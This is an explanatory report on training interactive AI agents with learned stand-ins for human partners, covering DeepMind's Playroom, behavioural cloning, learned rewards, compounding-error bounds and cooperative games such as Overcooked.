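# Training interactive agents with a learned stand-in for the human partner, and using inverse reinforcement learning to keep the interaction human-like

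## Why a learned agent takes the human's place in training

An interactive agent is an AI system that does things together with a person, such as a household robot that fetches what someone asks for or a video-game companion that takes typed instructions. Developers often train such an agent with a second learned agent that plays the human's part, because learning by trial and error takes a huge number of trials and running them with people is expensive. This report calls the agent in training the *learner* and its artificial counterpart the *partner model*.

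Two learned agents do not interact the way two people do, so a learner can become very good at working with its partner model and still do badly with a human. Developers try to reduce this difference with recordings of people, better partner models, and *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that infer from human behaviour what the human was trying to achieve.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind paper from December 2020, combines all of these elements. The team built a virtual room, recorded people playing together in it, and trained agents to take either player's role. The agents are now outdated (they saw the room at 96 × 72 pixels and had a vocabulary of about 550 words), but the team explained at length why it had replaced the human, and most of the explanation still applies.

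### The Playroom

The room, which the team named the Playroom, is L-shaped, with long walls of 6 to 10 metres. For every episode, the software moves the doors, windows and shelves and brings in a new selection of furniture, toys and household objects in random colours. Two players share the room. Each steers a robot that can move, look around and pick things up, and each can type messages to the other.

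The *setter* poses a task and the *solver* carries it out. At the start, only the setter sees a prompt, such as "Ask the other player to lift something", sometimes with a modifier like "Try to refer to objects by colour". The setter walks around to see what the room contains, then makes up an instruction that fits the prompt. Some prompts call for a question instead, and the solver types an answer. The setter presses a key to end the episode once the solver has succeeded or clearly cannot. Otherwise, the episode ends automatically after two minutes.

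The players were contractors paid by the hour. The team seated setters and solvers apart so that they could communicate only through the game, swapped their roles every 30 minutes and reshuffled the pairs every hour. It recorded 610,608 episodes with an average length of 55 seconds. The setters produced 320,144 different utterances from 24 basic prompts, and this variety is the main reason for having people improvise instead of reading from a script.

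The paper describes the dataset as about two years of interaction, while Abramson and colleagues, in their summary on DeepMind's website, wrote "more than a year". Both can be right, because the episodes add up to roughly 1.06 years of room time and every episode has two players.

### One episode and the terms it illustrates

In one recorded episode, the prompt told the setter to ask the solver to lift something. The setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver went to the table, found a blue keyboard there, and lifted it. The researchers counted the episode as a success, although the setter had presumably meant the aeroplane.

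A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything the player has observed so far. In the Playroom agents, the policy is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces 15 actions a second, each a combination of looking, moving, grabbing, emitting a word or doing nothing. When the magenta table is straight ahead and the instruction is on the screen, a good solver policy puts most of its probability on walking forward.

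A *trajectory* is the sequence of one player's observations and actions. In this example, it consists of every frame the solver saw on the way to the table, the line of text, and every key press and mouse movement up to the grab. The *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including where the players and objects are and what the setter has asked for. The *state distribution* is how often each state arises when given players interact, and it depends heavily on who is playing. A human solver will often be standing in front of the object the setter asked for, while an untrained agent that moves at random will almost never get there.

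*Behavioural cloning* is supervised learning on the recordings. The training software feeds the network what the human saw and adjusts it so that the human's actual next action becomes more probable. It minimises

$$-\sum_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t}),$$

averaged over the recorded trajectories, where $\pi$ is the policy, $a_t$ the human's action at step $t$, and $o_{\le t}$ everything the human had observed up to then. The agent never acts while it learns this way. When it finally does act, its mistakes carry it into situations that the recordings do not cover, where it makes more mistakes.

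In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts during training and receives a *reward*, a number that scores each step. The algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. In the keyboard episode, giving a reward of 1 when the solver lifts the right object and 0 otherwise would require a programmer to define "the right object" in advance. A checker that accepted only the aeroplane would have given 0 to a solver who followed the instruction exactly as worded.

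Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses demonstrations to estimate a reward that would explain the recorded behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on that estimate. From many episodes in which people hear "lift the X", walk to an X and lift it, the method might infer a reward that rises when the solver finds and grabs a matching object. Unlike cloning, this lets the agent practise. A solver that has wandered into the wrong corner has no recording to copy, but it can learn by trial and error how to obtain reward again.

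### Why training with live people was impractical

A person can judge the interaction when a program cannot. Abramson and colleagues considered training on human judgments from the start but decided against it, mainly because of an argument from information theory.

Suppose a rater watches an untrained solver and marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Write $B$ for the behaviour and $Y$ for the verdict. The information that the verdict gives about the behaviour cannot exceed the entropy of the verdict, which measures how unpredictable it is:

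$$I(B;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid B) \le H(Y).$$

For a yes-or-no verdict with success probability $p$, the entropy is $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. It peaks at 1 bit when the agent succeeds half the time and falls to about 0.011 bit when the agent succeeds once in 1,000 trials. Almost every verdict is then "failure", which the rater could have predicted without watching, and a run of identical verdicts gives the algorithm no way to prefer one attempt over another. At 55 seconds an episode, those 1,000 trials would take a person about 15 hours and produce, on average, one success.

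Raters could compare failures and pick the less bad one. Abramson and colleagues accepted that comparisons would help somewhat, but expected long stretches early in training in which nobody could see any improvement. They explained these plateaus with the performance difference lemma, a standard result about the gap between an expert policy $\pi^*$ and a learner's policy $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\pi}=\sum_s \pi^*(s)\sum_a\big(\pi^*(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

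$V$ is the average reward a policy collects, $\pi^*(s)$ is how often the expert is in state $s$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the reward the learner would go on to collect after taking action $a$ in that state. The sum is weighted by the *expert's* state frequencies, so to close the gap, the learner must choose well in the states where a competent person would be. An untrained agent hardly ever reaches those states, so it gets almost no feedback in them.

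Every term in the formula is zero when the learner's action probabilities equal the expert's. Cloning tries to make them equal, and it has a human action to learn from at every time step, whereas a rater gives one verdict per episode.

This is a good argument for starting with imitation, but a weaker one for keeping people out of training altogether, because it applies only to agents that nearly always fail. Raters judged that the Playroom agent trained by cloning alone succeeded in about 20% of episodes. At that rate, a verdict can carry up to 0.72 bit of information, some sixty times as much as before.

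Even then, live people can't supply enough interaction for training, because a person can play with only one agent at a time, at normal speed. DeepMind's reinforcement learning ran on 2,000 processes with four rooms each, so putting a live setter in every room would have required 8,000 people at once. Two years later, in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Interactive Agents Team (2022) still considered reinforcement learning during live interaction difficult, because most algorithms were too unstable and needed too much data.

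The entropy limit also applies to much larger systems. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks that take people about an hour and a half and that OpenAI's o3 model completes half the time. A pass-or-fail verdict is most informative at that success rate, but it still yields less than 1 bit per million tokens (word fragments) if an attempt outputs more than a million tokens.

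### Posing the task and judging the result

A person who trains an agent by playing with it poses tasks and judges whether the agent did what they wanted. The Playroom team gave each of these jobs to a different piece of software.

During training, a partner model poses the tasks. One copy of the agent plays the setter, which receives a random prompt, looks around the room and gives an instruction. Another copy plays the solver. In one episode, the setter asked for a white robot to be put on the bed, and the solver found the robot and put it there.

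The solver receives a learned reward from a *discriminator*, a classifier that learns to tell recorded human solvers from agent solvers. The reward is higher the more the solver's behaviour resembles the human recordings. This method is a variant of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

An agent can resemble a human solver without satisfying the setter. People in the recordings mistype, fumble objects and lose concentration, and Abramson and colleagues acknowledged that imitation alone cannot separate human skill from human error. Rewarding resemblance is still reasonable in the Playroom because raters marked more than 90% of the human episodes as successful. If the demonstrators often failed, the same reward would teach the agent to repeat their failures.

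Training on recordings alone is another way to deal with the shortage of human time. A year later, the same research programme moved to the Playhouse, a larger environment with several rooms. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Interactive Agents Team, 2021) used neither substitute and trained its agent only on recordings, of which the programme now had 2.94 years. The agent succeeded in 75% of interactions with cooperative people. This shows that recordings alone can produce an agent with that success rate, but it does not settle whether the partner model had been worthwhile, because the network and the environment had changed as well as the dataset.

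The reward returned in 2022, when the Interactive Agents Team trained a reward model on 5.1 million marks that human raters had made to flag progress and mistakes. The scoring was therefore based on human judgement, and the tasks came from recordings of human setters. In December 2025, *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) used Gemini, Google's family of foundation models, for both jobs so that a game-playing agent could teach itself new skills. One model proposes tasks, another scores the attempts, and a third is the agent. The agent still trains in the Playhouse, among other environments.

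### Two meanings of "interactive imitation learning"

In robotics, the phrase usually refers instead to interaction between the learner and a teacher. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, defines interactive imitation as expert supervision in the states the learner itself reaches, whether the algorithm asks an expert what to do, the robot requests help, or a person takes over the controls. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) also includes teachers who only grade how well the robot is doing. In the Playroom, an expert would watch the solver and steer it back when it headed for the wrong table.

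The agent here learns by imitating people who are interacting with each other. In the recordings, one person asks and another responds. The agent is meant to learn one side of that exchange, and nobody needs to correct it while it trains. A project can combine this kind of imitation with human correction. In 2022, the Interactive Agents Team also recorded sessions in which a second person watched the agent and took over its avatar whenever it was failing.

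### Three kinds of data

Records of interaction differ by who is playing, and the Playroom team used each kind differently.

| Data | Setter | Solver | Use in the Playroom project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-human | Person | Person | Behavioural cloning; examples of human behaviour for the discriminator |
| Agent-agent | Agent | Agent | Reinforcement learning for the solver |
| Human-agent | Person | Agent | Testing the finished agent |

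*Setter replay* is a mixture that fits no single row of the table. The software repeats a recorded human setter's actions step by step while the solver agent acts freely, so the instruction is human but the setter cannot respond to anything the solver does.

The table also shows the central difficulty, which is that the learner trains on human-human and agent-agent data but is then used for human-agent interaction, which was not part of its training. Even the length of an episode differs. When the team generated episodes for raters, a live setter could stop the game on seeing that the solver had finished or had no chance of finishing. A setter agent could not stop the game, so agent-agent episodes always ran for the full two minutes.

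How the person behaves is more important. Someone who wanted the aeroplane and sees an agent pick up the keyboard might rephrase the request, wait to see what happens, or give up. The human-human recordings show people reacting to other people, and the agent-agent episodes contain no people, so the learner has no examples of a human reacting to its own actions.

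## Why two learned agents behave differently from two people

A cloned agent's first mistake can be very small. A cloned solver asked to lift the object next to the magenta table might turn a few degrees too far and end up beside the table, facing the wall. Hardly anyone in the recordings stood there with the task unfinished, so the solver's next action is more likely to be wrong than its first.

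A human setter who sees the solver keep facing a wall might type another message. A cloned setter is also in an unfamiliar situation, because its training did not cover a partner that does this. Whatever it does next creates another unfamiliar situation for the solver.

### How much a small error can cost

The performance difference lemma, which the Playroom team used to explain why untrained agents learn slowly, also puts a number on this drift. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ collects in an episode of $T$ steps, and let $\pi^*$ be the person's policy. Suppose the person steers at first and then hands over to the learner for the rest of the episode. Moving the handover forward one step at a time, from the end of the episode to the beginning, and adding up what each move costs gives

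$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi^*}\big[Q_t^{\pi}(s_t,\pi^*)-Q_t^{\pi}(s_t,\pi)\big].$$

Each bracket compares two continuations from a situation $s_t$ that the person has reached. The person chooses the next action in one, and the learner chooses it in the other. In both, the learner chooses all later actions.

The bracket is zero if the learner and the person would choose the same action. If they would choose different actions, it is at most the number of steps left, assuming each step is worth between 0 and 1, and that number is never more than $T$. A learner that disagrees with the person in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the person's situations therefore loses at most $T \times T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$.

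Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in 2010. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restated it with its conditions. The cost of each step must lie between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ must be the error rate in the situations that the *expert* reaches. The bound describes the worst case, but it is tight, meaning that in some problems a cloned policy's loss does grow with the square of the episode length.

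*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally derives how much reward a learner can lose when it imitates an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. The learner makes its first error at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. In the worst case, it then earns nothing for the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 500$, the expected loss is about 107 steps' worth of reward. Doubling the episode to 1,000 steps raises it to about 368, more than three times as much. If each error lost only the reward for its own step, the expected loss would be half a step in the shorter episode and one step in the longer one.

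A later error sometimes cancels an earlier one, but many errors can remain. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it. The program is trained with the correct previous item, but in use it relies on its own last output, which may be wrong. For the same $\epsilon$ and $T$, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 92 wrong items out of 500, compared with an average of half an item if the program always received the correct previous item.

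### When the loss grows only in proportion to length

The handover can also run the other way, with the learner steering first and the person taking over. The same total then becomes

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\big[Q_t^{\pi^*}(s_t,\pi^*)-Q_t^{\pi^*}(s_t,\pi)\big].$$

Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the person takes over immediately afterwards. The total loss is then at most $uT\epsilon'$, where $\epsilon'$ is the learner's error rate in the situations that the *learner* reaches. If an error adds loss only at the step where it occurs, $u$ is 1 and the loss grows linearly with the episode length $T$.

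Ross and colleagues point out that $u$ stays small whenever the expert could recover from an error within a few steps. In the Playroom, a person who turned too far would turn back, but a solver couldn't recover from a wrong answer because the raters counted only the first one. In the worst case, $u$ is as large as $T$, and the linear bound is no better than the quadratic one.

The linear bound is also hard to use because behavioural cloning reduces $\epsilon$, the error rate in human situations, but gives no guarantee about $\epsilon'$. To reduce $\epsilon'$, somebody has to show the learner what to do in the situations it reaches. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, lets the learner act, collects the expert's correct action for every situation the learner reached, adds these to the dataset and retrains the learner. This works, but it takes much of the human time that developers were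 trying to save.

### What later work changed

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic for the way people usually train neural networks. For years, researchers had taken the bound as a reason to expect plain cloning to go badly wrong in long episodes.

Instead of counting errors per decision, they looked at the probability that an episode contains any disagreement at all. This probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is steering, because both pass through the same situations until they first disagree. The change of state distribution, which caused the trouble in the older analysis, therefore adds nothing to it. If the learner minimises the logarithmic loss (the one in the previous section), its expected shortfall is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

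$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded episodes, $R$ the largest total reward an episode can bring, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner could have ended up with. The length of the episode enters only through $R$. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows linearly.

Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated walking robot and an Atari player over episodes of different lengths. They rescaled the rewards so that length alone could not change the score, and the clones did no worse in longer episodes. The result for text generation was similar but less clear-cut.

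Besides the choice of loss, the linear result requires that the same parameters serve all time steps, that the expert be deterministic, and that the set of possible policies include the expert's own. The Playroom agent meets the first condition, since a single network handles the whole episode, but not the other two. People who see the same room ask for different things, and a policy with a vocabulary of 550 words cannot reproduce everything people may type. For experts who vary their choices, Foster and colleagues proved that the number of recordings needed can still grow with the square of the episode length, although it grows only linearly when individual choices don't matter much.

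Errors can also grow faster than quadratically. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the length of the episode when actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint, and the imitator is a smooth, deterministic function of what it observes. This happens even in systems that look harmless. Plain cloning avoids the problem if the expert's demonstrations are spread out enough to show the learner what to do slightly off the usual path.

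The Playroom agent moved its view by choosing one of nine squares on the screen, then one of nine smaller squares inside it, and so on for five rounds. This makes its actions discrete, and errors with discrete actions compound at most polynomially. But the robot still moves through continuous space, so it isn't obvious how much discrete actions limit compounding errors here.

All of these results compare the learner with the expert in the same environment. For a solver, the environment includes the setter. Once a partner model replaces the human setter, the environment differs from the one in the recordings, even if the solver has learned its own part perfectly.

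### Two imitators in one room

Suppose an imitator departs from what a person would have done with probability 0.001 at each decision. At 15 decisions a second, 500 decisions take about 33 seconds, slightly longer than the 28 seconds that human solvers needed on average to carry out an instruction. The probability of at least one departure during that time is

$$1-0.999^{500}\approx 39\%$$

for one imitator playing with a person, and

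$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

for two imitators playing with each other. In the worst case described above, where everything after the first departure is wasted, the expected loss rises from about 107 of the 500 steps to about 184.

The error rate is invented, and the calculation makes several assumptions:

- Both imitators make 500 decisions, and their error rate stays the same until the first departure.
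- Errors are independent, both from one moment to the next and between the two players.
- The person never counts as departing, because human behaviour is the standard of comparison.
- Every departure counts equally, whether it is a slight turn of the head or the wrong object.

The assumption that errors are independent is the least realistic of these. An agent that can't recognise a hairdryer will make the same mistake in every episode with a hairdryer, and only in those episodes. For the same average error rate, this clustering means that fewer episodes contain an error than the formula predicts, but the affected episodes contain more errors.

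The two players' errors are also correlated, because both players are copies of one network. If the network confuses rockets with aeroplanes, the setter may ask for the aeroplane while looking at a rocket, and the solver may then bring the rocket. The exchange appears successful, and the mistake is exposed only when a person asks for an aeroplane. An agent-agent episode can therefore overstate the agents' ability as well as understate it.

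The formula also covers the interaction only up to the first departure, where the two pairings begin to differ substantially. A person can help a solver that has gone wrong, which keeps $u$ small. A partner model is also in an unfamiliar situation at this point, so its error rate is likely to rise above 0.001 just when the solver needs help.

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the older analysis to joint behavioural cloning, which learns the actions of all players together. The bound is again quadratic in episode length. Adding a second imitator therefore does not change the exponent, but it raises the error rate to roughly $2\epsilon$ in this example.

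Unusual behaviour by a partner can also be useful during data collection. In *R2BC* (2025), a demonstrator controls one agent at a time while the others act alongside it, so the demonstrations include responses to imperfect teammates. In simulation, this method did much better than joint cloning and about as well as DAgger with an artificial expert that could correct the whole team. The researchers suspect that the teammates' variability worked like noise deliberately added to demonstrations, which exposes the learner to more situations and shows it how to recover. Their hypothesis fits the result about spread-out demonstrations. Unlike two clones practising together, however, these teams included a competent demonstrator who could respond to the unusual behaviour.

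### What the recordings leave out

More data would lower the error rate, but some of the difference between two agents and two people comes from things the recordings do not contain.

The setter in the magenta-table episode had a particular object in mind, but the recording contains only what the person saw, typed and did. A network trained on it learns which words people tend to type when they see a similar view. It can produce a good instruction without representing any particular object as the target, because the cloning objective doesn't require it to. When the solver then lifts the keyboard, a human setter can tell whether this is what they meant, but the cloned setter's instruction may have had no intended object.

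The data also contains few examples of people recovering from mistakes, partly because of the rules of the game. Human setters typed about one message per episode, so they rarely tried to explain something a second time. They could also end an episode after an obvious mistake, so many recordings of failure stop just before the part a partner model would need to learn from.

People in the Playroom do nothing most of the time. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes how the team shortened every run of inactivity to two steps when preparing the data, which kept the network from learning mainly to stand still. Shortening the pauses also removed the evidence of how long a person waits for a partner before acting, and waiting is often the right response in an interaction.

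The recordings contain people's mistakes. Raters marked roughly one in fifteen of the human instruction-following episodes as failures, and cloning gives those episodes the same weight as the rest. Before training, the software corrected many misspellings using a table of known typing errors and a search for similar words, but it had no way to correct fumbled objects or moments of inattention. Removing the failed episodes would only partly help, because people also fumble in successful episodes.

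A mistake is worse when a network has learned it from people than when a person makes it. A person who drops a toy usually notices and picks it up. A network that has learned to drop toys about as often as people do must also have learned to notice the drop and pick the toy up from a new place.

### Measuring what the setter says

Whenever a setter named an object with a colour, such as "blue keyboard", the Playroom team's software checked whether the room contained one. The software also recorded message length and the entropy of the setter's word frequencies, which is higher when a speaker uses a wider range of words. The table also includes the share of episodes in which an agent playing both roles succeeded in both.

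| Player | Named colour and object present | Words per message | Word entropy | Success in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.0% | 6.31 | 6.1 | Over 90% in each role |
| Strongest agent overall | 68.6% | 5.59 | 5.8 | 39.58% |
| Cloning with extra recognition tasks | 66.0% | 5.75 | 5.8 | 23.59% |
| Plain cloning | 24.1% | 5.67 | 5.8 | 10.38% |
| Plain cloning without vision | 7.7% | 5.68 | 5.9 | Not given |

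The plain clone wrote messages of nearly human length with a nearly human range of words, but about three quarters of the coloured objects it named were not there. Even the agent without vision matched people on both language measures about as well as the strongest agent did. Anyone who judged the setters by how their messages read would therefore have missed their most serious problem, which was naming objects that were not there.

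The team traced the problem to how seldom people type. Only about one in 2,000 time steps in a recording contained a message, and plain cloning produced poor language no matter how long training lasted. The researchers suspected that the much more frequent movements dominated the learning, but did not test this fully. They fixed most of the problem by adding two tasks. One required the network to tell whether an instruction and a set of images came from the same episode, and the other whether a particular coloured object was in view. The learned reward did little to improve the setter's accuracy, which is unsurprising because only the solver received it.

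The check is imperfect, since even people scored only 87.0% on it. They sometimes used colour words missing from the software's dictionary, and a setter may have good reason to mention something absent, as in "Is there a train in the room?" The check also ignores spatial relations, so "the blue keyboard under the bed" passes if there is a blue keyboard anywhere. It doesn't measure variety either, so an agent that asked for the same visible ball in every episode would get a perfect score.

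The check also doesn't measure compounding error. To treat all agents alike, the software showed them what human setters had seen in held-out recordings and collected the words they would have produced. The human setters had already walked around the room and found something worth looking at, so the 68.6% measures how well the agent describes a view that a human chose. An agent that explores the room by itself may find less worth describing.

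### Measuring success when agents play both roles

The agents had to navigate on their own in the episodes used to measure joint success. Human raters judged the setter and the solver separately, and an episode counted as a success only if both succeeded. The strongest agent's joint success rate was 39.58%, compared with about 57% when it acted only as the solver and followed recorded instructions from people.

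People succeeded more than 90% of the time in each role. Assuming that the two figures describe the same mix of episodes, fewer than 10% of episodes fail on the setter's side and fewer than 10% on the solver's, so both sides succeed in more than 80%. This joint rate, unlike the separate rates for each role, can be compared directly with the 39.58% for two copies of the best agent, and it is at least twice as high.

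Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from the raters. When several raters judged the same human episode, individual raters agreed with the majority about 88% of the time for one role and 92% for the other. This disagreement is far too small to explain a gap of 40 percentage points, but it would matter when comparing two agents of similar quality.

A larger limitation is that the joint rate measures very little of the interaction. Raters saw the setter's side only up to its first message, and judged whether that message fitted the prompt and what the setter had seen so far. They saw the solver's side from that message onwards, so they never assessed how the setter reacted to the solver. A setter that gave a sensible instruction and then ignored the solver would have passed. The success rate also doesn't measure whether the agents behaved like people, since a solver can bring the right toy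 by a route that no person would take.

The team compared solvers with people more directly. During setter replay, the software checked whether the agent first lifted the same object as the human solver. This helps track an agent's progress during training, but it penalises legitimate choices. A solver that lifted the red aeroplane next to the magenta table would have counted as wrong because the person in the recording had lifted the keyboard.

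Developers can also score an agent by how much probability it gives to the actions that people took in held-out recordings. Cloning improves this score, which is closely related to $\epsilon$. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the agents trained with the learned reward predicted human actions less well than the agents trained by cloning alone, but raters found them more successful at carrying out instructions. Choosing between these agents by prediction score would therefore have favored the less successful ones. The score covers only situations that people reached, whereas the raters watched the agents act in situations that the agents' own actions had produced.

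## Choosing who plays the human: recordings, copies and populations

Without live people to pose tasks during training, developers either replay a recording of a person or have another agent pose the tasks. If they use an agent, they also have to decide how it should learn.

### Replaying a recorded setter

For setter replay, the software rebuilds the room as it was at the start of a recorded episode. In a replay of the magenta-table episode, the human setter's avatar would then look at the red aeroplane and type the same message, while the learner acts freely as the solver.

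In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the team used replay to get training started. The agent was learning to be a setter while it practised as a solver, so its early instructions were often impossible to carry out, and the solver could learn nothing from them. The team therefore replayed recordings of human setters in half of the solver's training episodes and had an agent play the setter in the other half. Replay improved the agent and shortened training, but the team considered it helpful rather than crucial.

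Because the recorded setter cannot react, a learner that asks which of two balls to bring gets no answer. This matters more in the Playhouse, where recorded episodes last five minutes and the human setters watched the human solvers to decide when to give the next instruction. In a replay, the next instruction arrives at the recorded time even if the learner has not finished the last one. The setter's movements can also stop making sense, for example if the setter walks into a chair that the learner has just put where the floor was empty in the recording.

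The supply of recordings is also limited. The Playroom team set aside 549,468 episodes for training, which half of its 8,000 simulated rooms could have replayed at normal speed in about two hours. So much repetition could lead an agent to memorise particular episodes, but this does not seem to have happened two years later in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Its main agent, which also trained through replay, earned about as much reward in recordings it had never trained on as in those it had. These were new recordings of the same kind, however, so the result does not cover requests that nobody in the dataset made.

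Replay also requires an environment that software can reset. The Playroom team thought it impractical for real robots because someone would have to put every object back before each episode.

### A cloned setter that can react

A setter trained by behavioural cloning can respond to the learner and give instructions that nobody recorded. To be useful, the instructions have to make sense, be possible in the current room, and vary enough to teach the solver something new. The Interactive Agents Team set out these requirements in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and ran a first test of whether cloned setters met them.

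The team trained setters by cloning, using the same network design as for the solver, and froze them. It then trained solvers by reinforcement learning in an environment that included a frozen setter, and compared these solvers with ones trained by setter replay.

In live evaluation, people gave the agents instructions for five minutes at a time and judged the results. The two groups of solvers did about equally well. The team also tested the agents on situations recorded from human-agent interactions. The agent continued each situation from a given point ten times, and people judged every attempt. The two groups again did about equally well on a set of easier situations, but the solvers trained with cloned setters did significantly worse on a set of 162 difficult ones.

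The difficult situations came from sessions where the team asked people for instructions they thought the agent would struggle with. One person asked for a tower of white objects in the living room. A clone mostly gives instructions of kinds common in its training data, so its solver may rarely have practised anything like this. A complicated request also has more details that a clone can get wrong, so it is more likely to be impossible. Either effect would explain the result, but the team tested neither. It called the experiment an initial exploration and published the scores only as charts.

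Unlike recordings, cloned setters can react to a solver, so it is more surprising that they brought no advantage in live evaluation. Their reactions may not have been good enough for the solvers to learn from. Or the people in the test may have given mostly simple instructions, which a solver could carry out without further exchange.

### One network in both roles

In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the single network that played both roles acted as the setter whenever its input contained a prompt. The developer therefore doesn't have to train a second network, and what the network learns about objects and words in one role is available in the other. The disadvantage is that the solver's partner keeps changing. Reinforcement learning is meant to improve the solver, but it can also change the setter's behaviour because both roles use the same parameters. Continued cloning on the setter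 recordings pulls the setter back towards human behaviour. Freezing the setter would prevent this drift but would also keep it from improving.

Even after training, the setter was a less dependable source of tasks than a recording. Replay did not help it name coloured objects more accurately. The agent trained without replay scored 69.1% on that check, about the same as the agent trained with it. This is expected, because replay takes the setter's place and does not train it.

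The setter also sometimes failed to give any instruction, which left the solver with nothing to do. On recordings in which the human setter had sent exactly one message, the agent trained with replay averaged 0.856 messages per episode, so it must have been silent in at least 14% of episodes.

### A cooking game with a built-in score

All the setters described so far learned from people or were recordings of people. The Playroom team could not easily have trained a setter without human data, because the Playroom has no programmed score that rewards good instructions, and nothing would lead two agents trained from scratch to use English.

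Researchers have tested partners without human data in a simpler environment based on the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. In the original version, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup served earns both players 20 points. They can't talk, so each has to work out what the other is doing by watching.

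Write $V(\pi,\mu)$ for the average score when a learner $\pi$ plays with a partner $\mu$. What the developer wants is a high average over the people who will use the agent,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[V(\pi,h)\big],$$

where $h$ is a person's way of playing. In *self-play*, the learner practises with a copy of itself and maximises $V(\pi,\pi)$ instead. With a cloned human $\mu_{\text{BC}}$ as the partner, it maximises $V(\pi,\mu_{\text{BC}})$.

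Self-play has produced excellent players of Go and other competitive games, but it works less well for cooperation. A partner's mistakes can ruin the plan of an agent that has prepared for perfect play, whereas an opponent's mistakes do it no harm. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used two small examples to explain this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the agent chooses a move that will earn it 3 points if the opponent plays perfectly, and it gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses a move that will earn 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1 point, the worst possible result.

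Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 usable games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split the games into two halves and used behavior cloning to train a human model on each half. They used one model as the learner's training partner and kept the other for testing. They also tried GAIL, the method behind the Playroom's learned reward, for making the human models, but cloning worked better in preliminary experiments.

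The clones sometimes repeated an action that had no effect, such as walking into the other player, so the researchers made a clone act at random after three time steps in the same position. A learner that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let the clone do all the cooking. In four of the five kitchens, the researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the learner's copy of itself with the clone.

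Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with the same kind of agent throughout. The agent had trained through self-play, in a group of three agents that learned together, or with the cloned human. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as high as the better alternative in the other two. Across all kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant over self-play (p = .01) and over the group of three (p < .01).

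Before this analysis, the researchers removed 41 games that were broken or had participants who were not trying to cooperate. Many of these participants seemed to be getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06), so the case for a cloned partner over self-play was promising but not very strong.

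The researchers also described how the self-play agents failed. In a kitchen with two pots, an agent waited at the one it always used while the person was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents usually played as if both players would go round in a particular direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the clone adapted more often.

The clone may have helped because it was more random than a self-play partner, rather than because it resembled a person. That randomness would have led the learner into a wider range of situations, which alone might make the learner more adaptable. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely but could not rule it out. If it were correct, developers might get the same benefit from varied artificial partners without recording anyone.

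### Agents trained together that could still help people

Some agents trained without any human data do work with people. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) trained an assistant together with a *principal*, an agent that stood in for the assistant's future user. The two moved around a grid of 25 squares with ten pieces of fruit on it, and only the principal knew whether to collect lemons or plums. Both players gained a point for each piece of the right fruit collected and lost a point for each piece of the wrong fruit. The game ended after ten time steps.

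The agents learned their roles at the same time from the shared score. They could communicate only by moving, so the assistant had to work out the right fruit from the principal's actions. In a related experiment, the agents developed a kind of question and answer. The assistant stepped into the principal's view when it was unsure about an object, and the principal moved a step closer to the object only if the assistant should collect it.

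Ten people who knew nothing about the research took over the principal's role in the fruit game. Each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 games alone.

| Players | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained principal and assistant | 4.6 |
| Person and assistant | 4.2 |
| Trained agent alone | 3.9 |
| Person alone | 3.8 |

People did significantly better with the assistant than without it, even though it had never encountered a person during training. This probably worked because the principal's signals are a natural part of playing the game. A player collects a lemon by walking to it, which also shows the assistant which fruit to look for, so people give the right signal without having to learn it.

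Many signals that agents develop together are less natural. Carroll and colleagues point out that in the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. A person would have no reason to interpret the hint that way.

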